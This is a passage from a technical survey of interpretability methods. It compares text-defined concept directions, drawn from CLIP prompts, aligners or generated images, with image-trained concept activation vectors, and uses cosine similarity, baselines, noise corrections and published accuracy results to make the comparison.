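Moayeri and colleagues considered both maps and found that moving the text into the target model was less effective. In the longer paper they suggest this is because CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than those of most models they studied, so the map has to predict many numbers from few. Another possible reason follows from the algebra. On the photographs used to fit the aligner, no direction in the target layer correlates more strongly with CLIP's score than $Wt$ does, because least squares maximises this correlation. In the example, the correlation with CLIP's score is 0.71 for scores along $Wt$ and 0.55 for scores along $Vt$. The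 mapped text is therefore at a disadvantage for recognising images, even when the map is as good as it can be.

That finding concerns recognition, though. For concept sensitivity, Pahde and colleagues argue that a mean difference is the better image-trained direction, and the same argument would favour the mapped text. Which model's features are mapped also affects how to read comparisons between methods. *LG-CAV* uses Text-to-Concept as a baseline but describes it as mapping CLIP's features into the target model's space, the version Moayeri and colleagues found weaker.

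$Wt$ and $Vt$ are always linear combinations of the 512 columns of $W$ and $V$, respectively. In a layer with 2,048 features, each method can therefore produce only directions in a subspace of at most 512 dimensions. An image-trained direction can lie anywhere in the layer's feature space, so it may have a component that no wording can reproduce.

An analyst who wants a text-defined counterpart to the mean difference can avoid both maps and compute $Ct$ directly from unlabelled photographs:

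$$Ct = \frac{1}{N} \sum_x \left(s(x) - \bar s\right)\left(f(x) - \bar z\right)$$

where $s(x) = t \cdot y(x)$ is CLIP's score for image $x$ and $\bar s$ is its average. Photographs with an above-average "striped" score pull the vector towards their features and the others push it away. With a yes-or-no score this is exactly the mean difference, up to a constant. The case for it here is algebraic and still needs an experiment, but it takes one pass over the photographs and introduces no aligner error.

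### CounTEX: moving an image by a difference between texts

CounTEX keeps its concept directions in CLIP's space and makes the image travel there and back. A small neural network, the projector, maps the target features into CLIP's space. The method adds multiples of the concept directions, and a second network, the inverse projector, maps the result back so that the rest of the target model can classify it:

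$$f(x) \;\rightarrow\; g_{\mathrm{inv}}\!\left(g_{\mathrm{proj}}(f(x)) + \textstyle\sum_c w_c\, v_c\right)$$

Kim, Oh and colleagues adjust the weights $w_c$ until the model predicts a chosen class. For example, the weights show how much "red" or "orange" is needed to change the prediction from tench to goldfish. They first train the two networks separately, each to predict an image's features in one space from its features in the other. They then fine-tune the networks together with an added cycle loss, which penalises differences between the original target features and those recovered after mapping to the other space and back.

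Since the inverse projector isn't linear, a step towards "striped" in CLIP's space becomes a different step in the target layer for each image. For a small step it is

$$v(x) = J(x)\, v_c$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of slopes of the inverse projector at that image's position in CLIP's space. There is no single CAV to compare with the image-trained one. The analyst can average $v(x)$ over many images, or replace the network with a linear map, in which case the step is $V v_c$ for every image. Either way, the vector describes how features change as the concept appears, so the mean difference is its natural partner.

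The maps lose some information. Kim, Oh and colleagues measured the squared error of the mapped features relative to the squared length of the true ones. With the full ImageNet training set, the error for ResNet-50 was 0.22 when mapping into CLIP's space and 0.23 when mapping back. Two images of the same class differ by 0.68 in CLIP's space and 0.77 in ResNet-50's, so the maps are clearly better than a guess from the class. With 50 unlabelled training images per class, which the researchers regard as adequate, the errors were 0.26 and 0.35. With ten, they were 0.39 and 0.59. Even an error of about a fifth could include most of the information about a concept that accounts for little of the variation between images.

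### LG-CAV: fitting a vector to CLIP's scores

*LG-CAV* trains a separate vector $v$ for each concept instead of using a general map between the models. The training uses a pool of about 1,000 unlabelled "probe" images. CLIP scores each image by the cosine between its image embedding and the concept's text embedding, and training adjusts $v$ until its cosines with the target model's features for the same images match those scores.

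The text embedding is an average over nearly 30 templates, such as "a bright photo of the …" and "a sketch of the …". *LG-CAV* uses the images with the highest and lowest CLIP scores as probes, which worked better than choosing them at random. Adding more images helped at first, then stopped helping.

Matching CLIP's raw scores worked poorly, because cosines between a text and an image have a different average and spread from cosines in the target layer. Gaussian alignment corrects for this. It estimates the mean $\mu_T$ and standard deviation $\sigma_T$ of the cosines between pairs of probe images in the target layer, does the same for CLIP's text scores ($\mu_C$ and $\sigma_C$), and rescales each CLIP score $s(x)$:

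$$\tilde s(x) = \mu_T + \sigma_T\, \frac{s(x) - \mu_C}{\sigma_C}, \qquad L(v) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{x \in R} \left(\cos(v, f(x)) - \tilde s(x)\right)^2$$

where $R$ is the set of probe images. Suppose CLIP's scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and cosines in the target layer average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. An image with a CLIP score of 0.26 is two standard deviations above average, so its new target is 0.70.

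This method also regresses CLIP's score on the target features, so its vector resembles $Wt$, but three differences matter when comparing them. First, the vector can point anywhere in the target layer, while $Wt$ is confined to 512 dimensions. Second, with 1,000 images and 2,048 features, many vectors would match the scores equally well, so the result depends on where training starts and when it stops. Third, the loss has no offset, so the vector itself has to produce the average score.

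The missing offset can have a large effect. Scale every probe image's features to length one and let $m$ be their average. The average cosine between pairs of images is about $m \cdot m$, so $\mu_T \approx |m|^2$. A vector of length one that matches the rescaled scores on average has $v \cdot m = \mu_T$, and its cosine with $m$ is therefore

$$\frac{\mu_T}{|m|} \approx \sqrt{\mu_T}$$

With $\mu_T = 0.5$ this is 0.71. Two LG-CAVs for unrelated concepts would then have a cosine of about 0.5 because both point towards the average image. An image-trained direction with no component along the average image could not have a cosine above 0.71 with either of them, however well CLIP represented the concept. Subtracting the average feature from every image before fitting should remove most of this problem, and the mismatched-concept baseline will at least reveal any that remains.

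*LG-CAV* adds a reweighting step that gives more influence to probe images that resemble the concept consistently. It computes each probe image's cosine similarities with a set of labelled concept photographs and weights the image in proportion to $\exp(-\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those similarities. Because this step needs labelled photographs, the resulting direction is a hybrid of text-defined and image-trained. The weights barely differ, since an image with $\sigma = 0.05$ gets only about 10% more weight than one with $\sigma = 0.15$.

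In the tests on the Broden collection that give its main results, every version *LG-CAV* compares is a hybrid of text and photographs, including the versions without reweighting. For each concept, *LG-CAV* used ten photographs with the concept and ten without, and added the ordinary CAV classification loss on those 20 photographs to its own loss. The version that uses words alone, with Gaussian alignment and averaged templates, appears in a different set of experiments, in which *LG-CAV* uses the vectors to improve classifiers. Measuring what the words contribute requires building that version, because a hybrid will agree with an image-trained direction partly because both were trained on the same photographs.

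### Directions from generated images

Training a CAV on generated images needs no map between the spaces, so it works in any layer. Astolfi and colleagues used the last two convolutional layers of four networks, while the main experiments with the text-embedding methods used the final features.

Astolfi and colleagues inserted each concept's name into a prompt template, using one template for objects and another for textures. They requested a realistic photo of each object "in its natural setting", and for textures a close-up in which the concept dominates the image, encouraging "rich, colorful surfaces". They generated images with Flux 1.1 Schnell, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and GPT-Image-1, then computed mean-difference directions from them.

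The prompts add more to the images than the concept itself. If "natural setting" gives every generated golf ball a lawn, the direction will partly represent grass, as it would with photographs. If every texture image has a colourful surface, the directions for "cracked" and "striped" will both partly represent colourful surfaces. Variety is also limited, and Astolfi and colleagues note that GPT-Image-1 often repeats a style. Generating more images from the same prompt won't correct any of this, so it makes sense to vary the prompt as well as the random seed.

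The negatives need the same care. Astolfi and colleagues contrast both the generated and the real concept images with the same negatives, which tends to raise the cosine between the two directions. If those negatives are real photographs, the mean difference for the generated concept images also includes whatever distinguishes generated images from real ones. Generating the negatives too, with the same model and a neutral prompt, would cancel most of that difference.

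In *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models*, Campi, De Santis and colleagues (2025) screen the generated images with a model that embeds both images and text, and remove those with errors or artefacts before training. This prevents a malformed fin from contributing to "fin", but it also makes the direction depend on the screening model. They also fine-tuned the image generator on a few real photographs of the concept. A direction trained on images from the fine-tuned generator is a hybrid of text-defined and image-trained, even though all of those images are synthetic.

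### Matching each direction with an image-trained one

A classifier direction and a mean difference computed from the same photographs can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 or lower, so using different estimators for the text and image directions can look like a disagreement between words and images. The table pairs each text-defined direction with the image-trained estimator closest to it. All the methods except image generation also need a vision-language model.

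| Method | Inputs besides the concept's words | Kind of vector | Matching image-trained estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-Concept | Unlabelled images | $Wt$, the weights that best predict CLIP's text score | Classifier direction, ideally from least squares |
| TextCAVs | Unlabelled images and sentences | $h(t)$, an estimate of typical features for the text | Mean difference, after subtracting the mapped neutral phrase |
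| CounTEX | Unlabelled images, a neutral phrase, the concept's category | A step in CLIP's space that becomes a different step in the target layer for each image | Mean difference, after averaging the steps |
| LG-CAV, words only | Unlabelled probe images, selected for each concept | Weights that reproduce rescaled CLIP scores, plus a component along the average image | Classifier direction, after centring the features |
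| LG-CAV as tested on Broden | The same, plus ten labelled images with the concept and ten without | Hybrid | Classifier direction from photographs the hybrid did not use |
| Generated images | A text-to-image model and negatives | Whatever the chosen estimator gives; a mean difference in Astolfi and colleagues' work | The same estimator on real photographs |

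## Comparing the two directions by cosine similarity

When both directions are in the same layer and come from matching estimators, the cosine takes one line to compute:

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

Deciding whether a cosine such as 0.54 is high or low requires a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the cosine that directions for unrelated concepts reach, and the ceiling is the highest cosine that the noise in the two directions allows.

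### The floor

Two random directions in a layer with $m$ features have an average cosine of zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{m}$. For the 2,048 features in the last layer of a ResNet-50, this is 0.022, so a cosine of 0.1 would be more than four standard deviations above chance. This test is very easy to pass because concept directions aren't random. Features vary together, so the directions can effectively differ in fewer dimensions. Puścian (2026), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders*, measured this in SigLIP, a vision-language model similar to CLIP. Its image features have 768 dimensions but an effective rank of about 349, which is roughly the number of dimensions along which they vary substantially.

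A bigger problem is that directions for unrelated concepts can have a component in common, and the negatives are an obvious source of one. Take two unrelated concepts and let $a$ and $b$ be the differences between their average features and those of a typical photograph. Let $n$ be the same difference for the negatives. The mean-difference directions are then $a - n$ and $b - n$. If $a$, $b$ and $n$ are at right angles, and $a$ and $b$ have length 1 while $n$ has length $r$, the cosine between the two directions is

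$$\frac{(a-n)\cdot(b-n)}{|a-n|\,|b-n|} = \frac{r^2}{1+r^2}$$

Even without noise, two unrelated concepts have a cosine of 0.2 when the negatives are half as unusual as the concept images ($r = 0.5$), and 0.5 when they are just as unusual ($r = 1$). *Concept activation vectors* (2025) warns that CAVs can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of non-concept images, and demonstrates this weakness with an adversarial attack. Drawing new negatives for every direction removes the peculiarities of one sample, but any peculiarity of the whole pool remains.

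To compute the mismatched-concept baseline for $K$ concepts, the analyst fills a $K \times K$ table with the cosine between every text-defined direction and every image-trained one. The diagonal contains the matched cosines, and the average of the other entries is the baseline. The analyst has to choose negatives by the same rule for every entry, or the baseline won't be comparable to the matched cosines. The analyst can also count how often the matched cosine is the highest in its row, which would happen by chance in one of every $K$ rows on average.

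The choice of concepts affects the floor. "Striped" should be easier to separate from "kitchen" than from "chequered", so a table of textures gives a stricter test for "striped" than a table of assorted objects. The table of textures is therefore better for checking whether a direction represents stripes in particular or patterns in general.

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) studies Gemma 3 4B, a model that processes words and pieces of images in the same layers. It compares the model's vectors for the words "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. The cosines fluctuated widely from layer to layer and sometimes fell below zero. In the early and late layers, each word had a higher cosine with its own fruit than with the other one. In the middle layers, both words had higher cosines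 with white noise than with either fruit. A second model, InternVL 3 8B, did not show this anomaly. Two fruits are too few to establish how well words and images usually agree, but the results show that the same cosine can mean different things in different layers, and that it can mean little without a baseline such as white noise.

### The modality gap

Text embeddings also share a large component. According to *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), Liang and colleagues (2022) observed that CLIP's image and text embeddings form separate clusters, although its training is supposed to bring matching images and texts together. The offset between the clusters is called the modality gap.

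*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) measured its effect on photographs and captions from the MSCOCO collection. The average cosine was around 0.3 between two image embeddings or two text embeddings, and close to zero between an image and a text. Puścian found a similar pattern in SigLIP, with averages of 0.27 between image patches, 0.63 between pieces of text and 0.03 between patches and text.

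Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews the competing explanations. One is that the two encoders already produce separate, narrow cones of embeddings before training, and the training loss never closes the distance between them. Other experiments suggest that neither this starting point nor differences between the image and text data are responsible. *Cross the Gap* (2025) adds that the gap grows with a lower temperature, the training setting that controls how sharply the loss separates matches from near misses.

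The shape of the gap between image and text embeddings matters more for a cosine than its cause. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) found that the offset is almost the same for every image-text pair, and cites earlier evidence that it is perpendicular to the embeddings' meaningful variation. Subtracting one constant vector should therefore remove most of the gap.

A space with three dimensions is enough to show the effect. Let the first dimension be the gap, the second stripes, and the third something that happened to accompany stripes in the photographs, such as grassland. The text vector for "a photo of striped object" is $t = (3, 1, 0)$, the neutral prompt "a photo of object" is $t_0 = (3, 0, 0)$, and the image-trained direction is $v = (0, 1, 0.5)$. The first entry of $v$ is zero because $v$ is a difference between two groups of images, so whatever all images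 have in common cancels out. The raw cosine is

$$\cos(t, v) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{1.25}} = 0.28$$

Subtracting the neutral prompt gives $t - t_0 = (0, 1, 0)$, and

$$\cos(t - t_0, v) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.25}} = 0.89$$

The words and the photographs agreed about stripes all along. The grassland accounts for the remaining distance from 1.

The gap has the opposite effect on two text vectors, raising their cosine. If "wooden" is $(3, 0, 1)$, where the third dimension now stands for wood, its cosine with "striped" is 0.9 before the subtraction and 0 after. A text vector mapped into the target layer needs the same subtraction.

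Some researchers subtract an average instead of a neutral prompt. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) subtracts the average MSCOCO caption from each text vector and the average image from each image vector, while Wybitul and colleagues subtract the average over 100 assorted words. An average depends less on any single phrase, but a neutral prompt removes the effect of the template. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that accounting for the empty template made the labels for a model's components more faithful.

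Stronger corrections can create agreement that has little to do with individual concepts. Puścian rotated SigLIP's text features to fit the image features of the things they described. The average matched cosine rose from 0.02 to 0.51, but a single direction dominated the fit. After he removed the two most dominant directions from the features, the same procedure reached only 0.21. Much of the 0.51 seems to have come from aligning what all images share with what all texts share. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* also cites several studies in which a smaller modality gap didn't always improve performance. A correction helps only if it widens the difference between matched and mismatched cosines.

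A text vector may also contain a component that no image has. *Mind the Gap* (2025) splits the text vectors that CLIP uses as classifiers into a part inside the subspace of the image features and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part contributes nothing to classification, since its dot product with every image is zero, but it lengthens the vector. If it has length 0.8 in a text vector of length 1, the cosine can't exceed 0.6, even if the rest of the vector points exactly in the image-trained direction. For comparisons in CLIP's own space, it makes sense to project the text vector onto the image subspace first.

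### The ceiling and the correction for noise

The ceiling of $\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the self-agreement of the image-trained direction, assumes a noiseless text-defined direction. In practice text-defined directions have noise of their own, from the wording, the photographs behind the aligner or the sample of generated images. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the directions that the photographs and the words would give without noise, and let $s_v$ and $s_w$ be the self-agreements of $v$ and $w$. If the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other, it averages out of the dot product, which leaves

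$$v \cdot w \approx \sqrt{s_v s_w}\;(\mu \cdot \nu)$$

The ceiling is therefore $\sqrt{s_v s_w}$, and dividing the observed cosine by it estimates the cosine without noise. With an observed cosine of 0.54 and self-agreements of 0.7 and 0.9, the estimate is

$$\frac{0.54}{\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.9}} = \frac{0.54}{\sqrt{0.63}} = 0.68$$

The cosine similarity of 0.68 already allows for noise from the photographs, so adding more of them would not raise it much. The gap between 0.68 and 1 reflects a real difference between the two directions.

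The same correction raises a floor of 0.2 to about $0.2/0.79 = 0.25$. The matched cosine is then $(0.68 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25) = 0.57$ of the way from the floor to perfect agreement. If the floor comes entirely from unusual negatives, as in the calculation with $r$, this fraction is also the cosine between the concept parts alone.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails when both directions use the same negatives. For mean differences, sharing $N$ negatives adds about $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)/N$ to the dot product of the directions before they are scaled to length one, where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)$ is the total variance of the negatives' features. The analyst can subtract that amount or, more simply, use separate negatives. Reusing the concept photographs to fit the aligner can cause a similar problem. A corrected cosine well above 1 suggests shared data of this kind, or self-agreement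 estimates that are too low.

The order of averaging also matters, so results aren't comparable when one study averages cosines and another takes the cosine of averaged differences. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) uses CLIP directional similarity, which compares the change between two prompts with the change between two matching images, and averages the cosine over 100 image pairs. Single pairs are very noisy, and if their differences had a self-agreement of 0.1, the average cosine could not exceed $\sqrt{0.1} = 0.32$, even with a perfect text direction. Averaging the 100 image differences first and then taking one cosine would raise the self-agreement to 0.92 and the ceiling to 0.96.

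Prompt-embedding directions have a further limit unrelated to noise. Text-to-Concept, for instance, can only produce directions in a subspace of at most 512 dimensions. If $P$ projects onto that subspace, the highest cosine that any wording can reach with a unit-length image-trained direction $v$ is $|Pv|$. In a layer with 2,048 features, a random direction would give $\sqrt{512/2048} = 0.5$. *GR4CIL* (2026) makes a related argument about CLIP's own space, where a classifier built only from text features may miss image directions that help distinguish classes. Computing $|Pv|$ requires no prompts, so it is worth doing before rewriting any, because better wording can't help if the value is low.

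### The cosines for generated images

Astolfi and colleagues have published the most detailed comparison of this kind, using directions derived from generated images. Their 41 concepts consist of 13 textures, 10 materials, 10 object categories from ImageNet and 8 concepts from search engines, such as "fin" and "leopard print". They had 50 to 120 real photographs for each concept, 3,860 in total, and made 200 images per concept with each generator. They compared the directions in two late layers of each of four ImageNet classifiers: VGG-16, ResNet-50-V2, Inception-V3 and ConvNeXt.

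These layers output each feature at many positions in the picture. For the main results, Astolfi and colleagues averaged each feature over all positions before computing the direction. The original TCAV procedure keeps the positions separate, which in VGG-16 gives a vector of about 100,000 numbers. They list the cosine for every concept under both procedures, and the third column is the average of their values for the original procedure. The last two columns give the similarity of the images in CLIP's space, which they used as an outside check.

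| Generator | Mean cosine with real directions, positions averaged | Mean cosine with real directions, positions separate | CLIP similarity, generated and real | CLIP similarity, generated only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux 1.1 Schnell | 0.541 | 0.44 | 0.673 | 0.858 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.539 | 0.45 | 0.706 | 0.911 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.588 | 0.53 | 0.708 | 0.876 |

The standard deviations of the main cosines are about 0.2, so the cosines vary far more between concepts than between generators. Keeping the positions separate lowers the cosine by 0.06 to 0.10. This is plausible because the direction then also depends on where in the picture the concept tends to appear, and a generator may place it differently.

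Astolfi and colleagues describe the alignment as partial, but 0.54 is hard to interpret because they give no cosines between different concepts to serve as a floor. They used the same negatives for both directions, so the floor depends on those negatives. If the negatives were broad and the floor was 0.1, the match would be about half of what it could be, even before any correction for noise. If the floor was 0.5, the generated images would have contributed almost nothing specific to the concept. The first case seems more likely with ordinary random negatives, but confirming it would require the cosines between different concepts.

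They measured self-agreement by comparing directions from pairs of non-overlapping subsets of increasing size. It rose with the number of images for both real and generated sets, and was higher for the generated ones at every size. In the CLIP check, similarity was also higher among generated images of a concept (0.858 or more) than among real ones (0.743). Astolfi and colleagues interpret this as a lack of diversity, with the generators producing a narrower range of striped things than the world contains. The prompts may also be partly responsible, since close-ups and plain backgrounds make images more alike even if the stripes vary as much as real ones.

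On either reading, the high self-agreement means that noise in the generated images can't explain much of the mismatch. For noise alone to reduce a perfect match to 0.54, the product of the two self-agreements would have to be 0.29. If the directions from generated images had a self-agreement of 0.9, the self-agreement of those from real images would have to be as low as 0.32.

Real photographs probably have higher self-agreement than that. Campi and colleagues report 0.94 for "honeycombed", 0.93 for "taxi sign" and 0.89 for "newspaper", which they call quite low. The cosine between generated and real directions for "taxi sign" was only 0.46 to 0.67, depending on the generator, so noise in the photographs explains very little of that gap.

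Their study covered 34 concepts and used older generators. Their published values average to a cosine of 0.69 for both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, and 0.70 for the faster Turbo version of XL. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a few real photographs raised the average to 0.78. The resulting direction depends on both text and photographs, so the increase may partly reflect details that the generator copied from the photographs.

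The choice of concepts doesn't explain why these cosines are higher than those of Astolfi and colleagues. On the 32 concepts that appear in both studies, Astolfi and colleagues' cosines average 0.54 to 0.61, against 0.69 to 0.70 for the earlier study's generators without fine-tuning. The earlier study discarded faulty images, which may have helped. Newer generators may also be worse for training concept vectors, even though their pictures look better. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) argues that modern generators are unreliable sources of training data, based on ResNet-50 classifiers trained on the output of various generators.

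Campi and colleagues conclude that generated images can produce faithful CAVs, particularly for simpler concepts such as textures. Astolfi and colleagues, from the same research group, are much more cautious. A difference of 0.1 to 0.15 in the average cosine is weak evidence for such different conclusions, especially since neither study compares its cosines with a mismatched-concept baseline.

### The missing figure for prompt embeddings

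No published study appears to report the cosine between prompt-embedding directions and image-trained directions over a large set of concepts, although CLIP makes the comparison easy. *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* (2025) points out that CLIP's text-based classifier and a classifier trained on its image features differ only in where the weights come from. Researchers usually compare the accuracy of these classifiers rather than the angle between their weight vectors.

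Heyden, Ullah and colleagues (2026) come closest in *CAST*, which compares a text-defined direction with an image-trained one, although for whole classes rather than properties such as "striped". They fit a linear map from CLIP's text embeddings of the class names to an image classifier's weight vectors, and use it to predict the weights for a class the classifier has never seen. They then retrain the classifier with images of that class to get its true weight vector for comparison.

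In a two-dimensional plot for animals, the predicted and true weights for dolphin, bobcat, giraffe and seal almost coincide, while those for blue whale are furthest apart. The plotting method, t-SNE, doesn't preserve angles, so the plot doesn't show the cosine similarity between predicted and true weights. The main results are accuracies. Across 11 classifiers and four versions of CLIP, most combinations recognised 60–80% of the images of unseen animals. On a dataset of closely related bird species, the range was 22–36%. For the animals, using the text gave about the same accuracy as training on two labelled photographs per class.

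Heyden and colleagues also offer a way to anticipate failures. Their map can only use the part of a new text embedding that lies in the span of the embeddings it was fitted on, and sends the rest to zero. They measured the length of the lost part (between 0 and 1) and found that accuracy fell as it grew. Rewording the descriptions also changed this length, and accuracy varied by up to about 8 percentage points across eight description styles. The same calculation should be useful for CAVs, since a map fitted only on animal names may lose much of the embedding of a phrase like "cracked surface".

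There is also indirect evidence that CLIP's two encoders represent some concepts differently. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) measured how strongly "male" and "female" are associated with ideas such as "career" and "family", and found that the associations were distributed very differently in the image and text embeddings. A text-defined direction for "female" could therefore contain associations that the image-trained one lacks, or vice versa. However, these measurements are effect sizes and can't be converted into a cosine similarity.

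The missing figure would be easy to measure. The simplest version would use CLIP's own image encoder as the target model, which needs no aligner, and the 41 sets of photographs from Astolfi and colleagues. Their cosines for generated images would provide a point of reference. For each concept, the analyst would subtract the neutral prompt's embedding from the concept's text embedding and compare the result with a classifier direction and a mean difference, both computed from the photographs. Repeating this in a ResNet-50, with an aligner, would show how much the aligner reduces agreement.

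## Comparing the images that the two directions pick out

The analyst scores photographs along both $v$, the image-trained direction for "striped", and $w$, the text-defined one, to check whether the two directions pick out the same images. The photographs should not have been used to build either direction, and people should label which of them show stripes.

### Equal accuracy is not agreement

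AUROC and precision at $k$ compare each direction with the human labels. Precision at $k$ is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring photographs that people labelled as striped. Rank correlation and overlap compare the two directions with each other. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when both directions put all the photographs in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Overlap is the share of photographs that appear in both top-$k$ lists.

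Equally accurate directions can pick out different photographs. If each direction's top-10 list contains eight striped photographs, both have a precision of 80%. The lists may still have only three photographs in common, for instance because one direction ranks zebras and tigers highest and the other ranks shirts and awnings highest.

Whether three is low depends on how many striped photographs there are to choose from. Let $P$ of the $N$ photographs be striped, and let each list contain $c$ of them. If the two directions chose independently among the striped photographs and among the rest, the expected number in common would be

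$$\frac{c^2}{P} + \frac{(k-c)^2}{N-P}$$

Suppose each direction picks out eight photographs, all striped, and the two sets have three in common. If 50 of the 1,000 photographs are striped, two random sets of eight striped photographs would share 1.3 on average, so three is more agreement than accuracy alone would be expected to produce. If only 13 are striped, the average is 4.9, and three is the lowest possible overlap, since $8 + 8 - 13 = 3$. It therefore makes sense to report the overlap next to its expected value.

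Accuracy inflates the rank correlation too. If two directions each have an AUROC of 0.84 and unrelated errors, their scores still correlate at about 0.33 when half of the photographs show the concept, and at about 0.09 when 5% do (assuming bell-shaped scores). Computing the correlation separately for photographs with and without the concept avoids this.

The link between rank correlation and cosine similarity is looser than one might expect. If $S$ is the covariance matrix of the features, the correlation between the two sets of scores is

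$$r = \frac{v \cdot S w}{\sqrt{(v \cdot S v)(w \cdot S w)}}$$

This correlation is a cosine that gives more weight to features that vary more, and for bell-shaped features the rank correlation is close to it. In a layer with two uncorrelated features, of variance 9 and 1, the directions $(3, 1)$ and $(1/3, 1)$ have a cosine of 0.6 but a correlation of 0.78. The directions $(1, 3)$ and $(-1, 3)$ have a cosine of 0.8 but a correlation of zero, because their opposite signs on the first feature cancel their agreement on the second, which varies less.

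Two rankings can have a very high rank correlation and still disagree at the top. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* gives an example in which classes are ranked instead of photographs. Its method, EZPC, rebuilds CLIP's class scores from concept scores. On a dataset of bird species, the rebuilt and original rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.994, but the top class was the same for only 84% of images. Analysts usually look at the top images to see what a CAV represents, so the overlap between the two directions' top images needs to be measured separately.

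### The Broden experiment: ten photographs against a phrase

Published comparisons mostly report how accurate each direction is. *LG-CAV* measured accuracy for 468 Broden concepts on nine classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each concept, it took images labelled with only that concept as positives and drew an equal number of negatives at random from images of other concepts. It used ten positives and ten negatives for training and the rest for testing. Concept accuracy is the share of test images that the CAV's classifier gets right, and guessing would score 50%.

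The experiment also included OA-TCAV, which trains CAVs on images alone but uses adversarial training to make them more robust. The last column of the table averages the published values for the nine classifiers.

| Method | Concept accuracy, ResNet-18 | Average over nine classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Image-trained CAV | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| OA-TCAV | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Text-to-Concept | 70.0% | 70.4% |
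| LG-CAV hybrid, raw CLIP scores | 67.2% | 66.7% |
| LG-CAV hybrid with Gaussian alignment | 74.9% | 72.5% |
| The same with averaged templates | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Full LG-CAV hybrid | 77.5% | 74.6% |

Text-to-Concept beat the ordinary image-trained CAV on all nine classifiers, but only by 0.4 to 2.0 points. OA-TCAV in turn beat Text-to-Concept on all nine, using the same 20 images and no text, so part of the ordinary CAV's deficit comes from how it was trained. Its training made only ten passes over the 20 images and may not have converged.

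The full hybrid has a much larger lead, but it is hard to say how much of this comes from words, because the hybrid also trains on 1,000 unlabelled images that the image-trained CAV doesn't use. A fairer control would score those images with the image-trained CAV and retrain it on its own scores, so that both methods used the same images. Some of the 1,000 images came from the other Broden concepts, which also supplied the test negatives, so the hybrid may have trained on some test images.

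Guidance from raw CLIP scores made the hybrid less accurate than the ordinary CAV on every classifier. Accuracy also varied with the vision-language model. In *LG-CAV*'s further tests on ResNet-18, the full hybrid's accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 78.2% with different versions of CLIP and reached 79.9% with a successor, EVA-CLIP. In an earlier layer of ResNet-18, both methods were less accurate, but the hybrid still outperformed the ordinary CAV, at 71.0% against 64.7%.

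Accuracy also depends on the threshold above which an image counts as striped. A direction doesn't come with a threshold, so a good direction can score poorly if the threshold is badly chosen. AUROC avoids this problem. The data contain about 38 images per concept on average, which leaves about 28 test images with the concept and 28 without. The accuracy for a single concept therefore has a standard error of about 6 points, so a difference of one or two points between methods can be meaningful only in the averages across concepts.

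### Where photographs overtake words

*LG-CAV* used only ten images per concept to imitate a shortage of examples, which puts the image-trained CAVs at a disadvantage. Its plot of accuracy against the number of training images shows that image-trained CAVs represent their concepts poorly when images are few. We can estimate from self-agreement how many images they would need to match the text methods.

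Suppose that the features of images with and without the concept form two bell-shaped clouds, with a standard deviation of one in every direction and centres a distance $\delta$ apart. A direction with self-agreement $s$ has a cosine of about $\sqrt{s}$ with the ideal one, so the centres are only $\sqrt{s}\,\delta$ apart along it. With the threshold halfway between them,

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s}\,\delta}{2}\right)$$

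where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As the number of images $n$ grows, $s/(1-s)$ grows in proportion to it. Starting from 68.9% at ten images, the accuracy on ResNet-18, this gives the number of images needed to reach the other methods' results:

| Self-agreement at 10 images | Images needed to match Text-to-Concept (70.0%) | Images needed to match the full hybrid (77.5%) |
|---|---|---|
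| 0.2 | 12 | 35 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 54 |
| 0.4 | 12 | about 210 |
| 0.5 | 13 | no number is enough |

The numbers are per side, so 12 means 12 images with the concept and 12 without. The estimate is crude because it treats 468 concepts as one average concept, but the first result barely depends on the unknown self-agreement. Text-to-Concept's lead over the ordinary CAV was equivalent to two or three extra images on each side.

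The second result depends almost entirely on self-agreement. Kim, Oh and colleagues report a self-agreement of 0.73 for "stripe" with 30 images per side, which corresponds to 0.47 with ten. If that is typical, the image-trained CAV would level off at about 76%, below the hybrid. But the table adds photographs only for the image-trained CAV, and the hybrid would presumably improve with more too. A direct test would be to train both on 10, 20, 50 and 100 photographs and include a version of LG-CAV that uses words alone.

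### How well text scores match human labels

In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri and colleagues tested text-defined directions against human labels on RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes with labels for 28 attributes. They aligned a ResNet-50 with CLIP and used each attribute's text score to predict whether a photograph had the attribute. The average AUROC was 0.8, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75.

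With an AUROC of 0.8, many of the top-ranked photographs can still lack the attribute when it is rare. If 10% of photographs have the attribute and the scores are bell-shaped, about two-thirds of the top 1% would have it, and about half of the top 5%.

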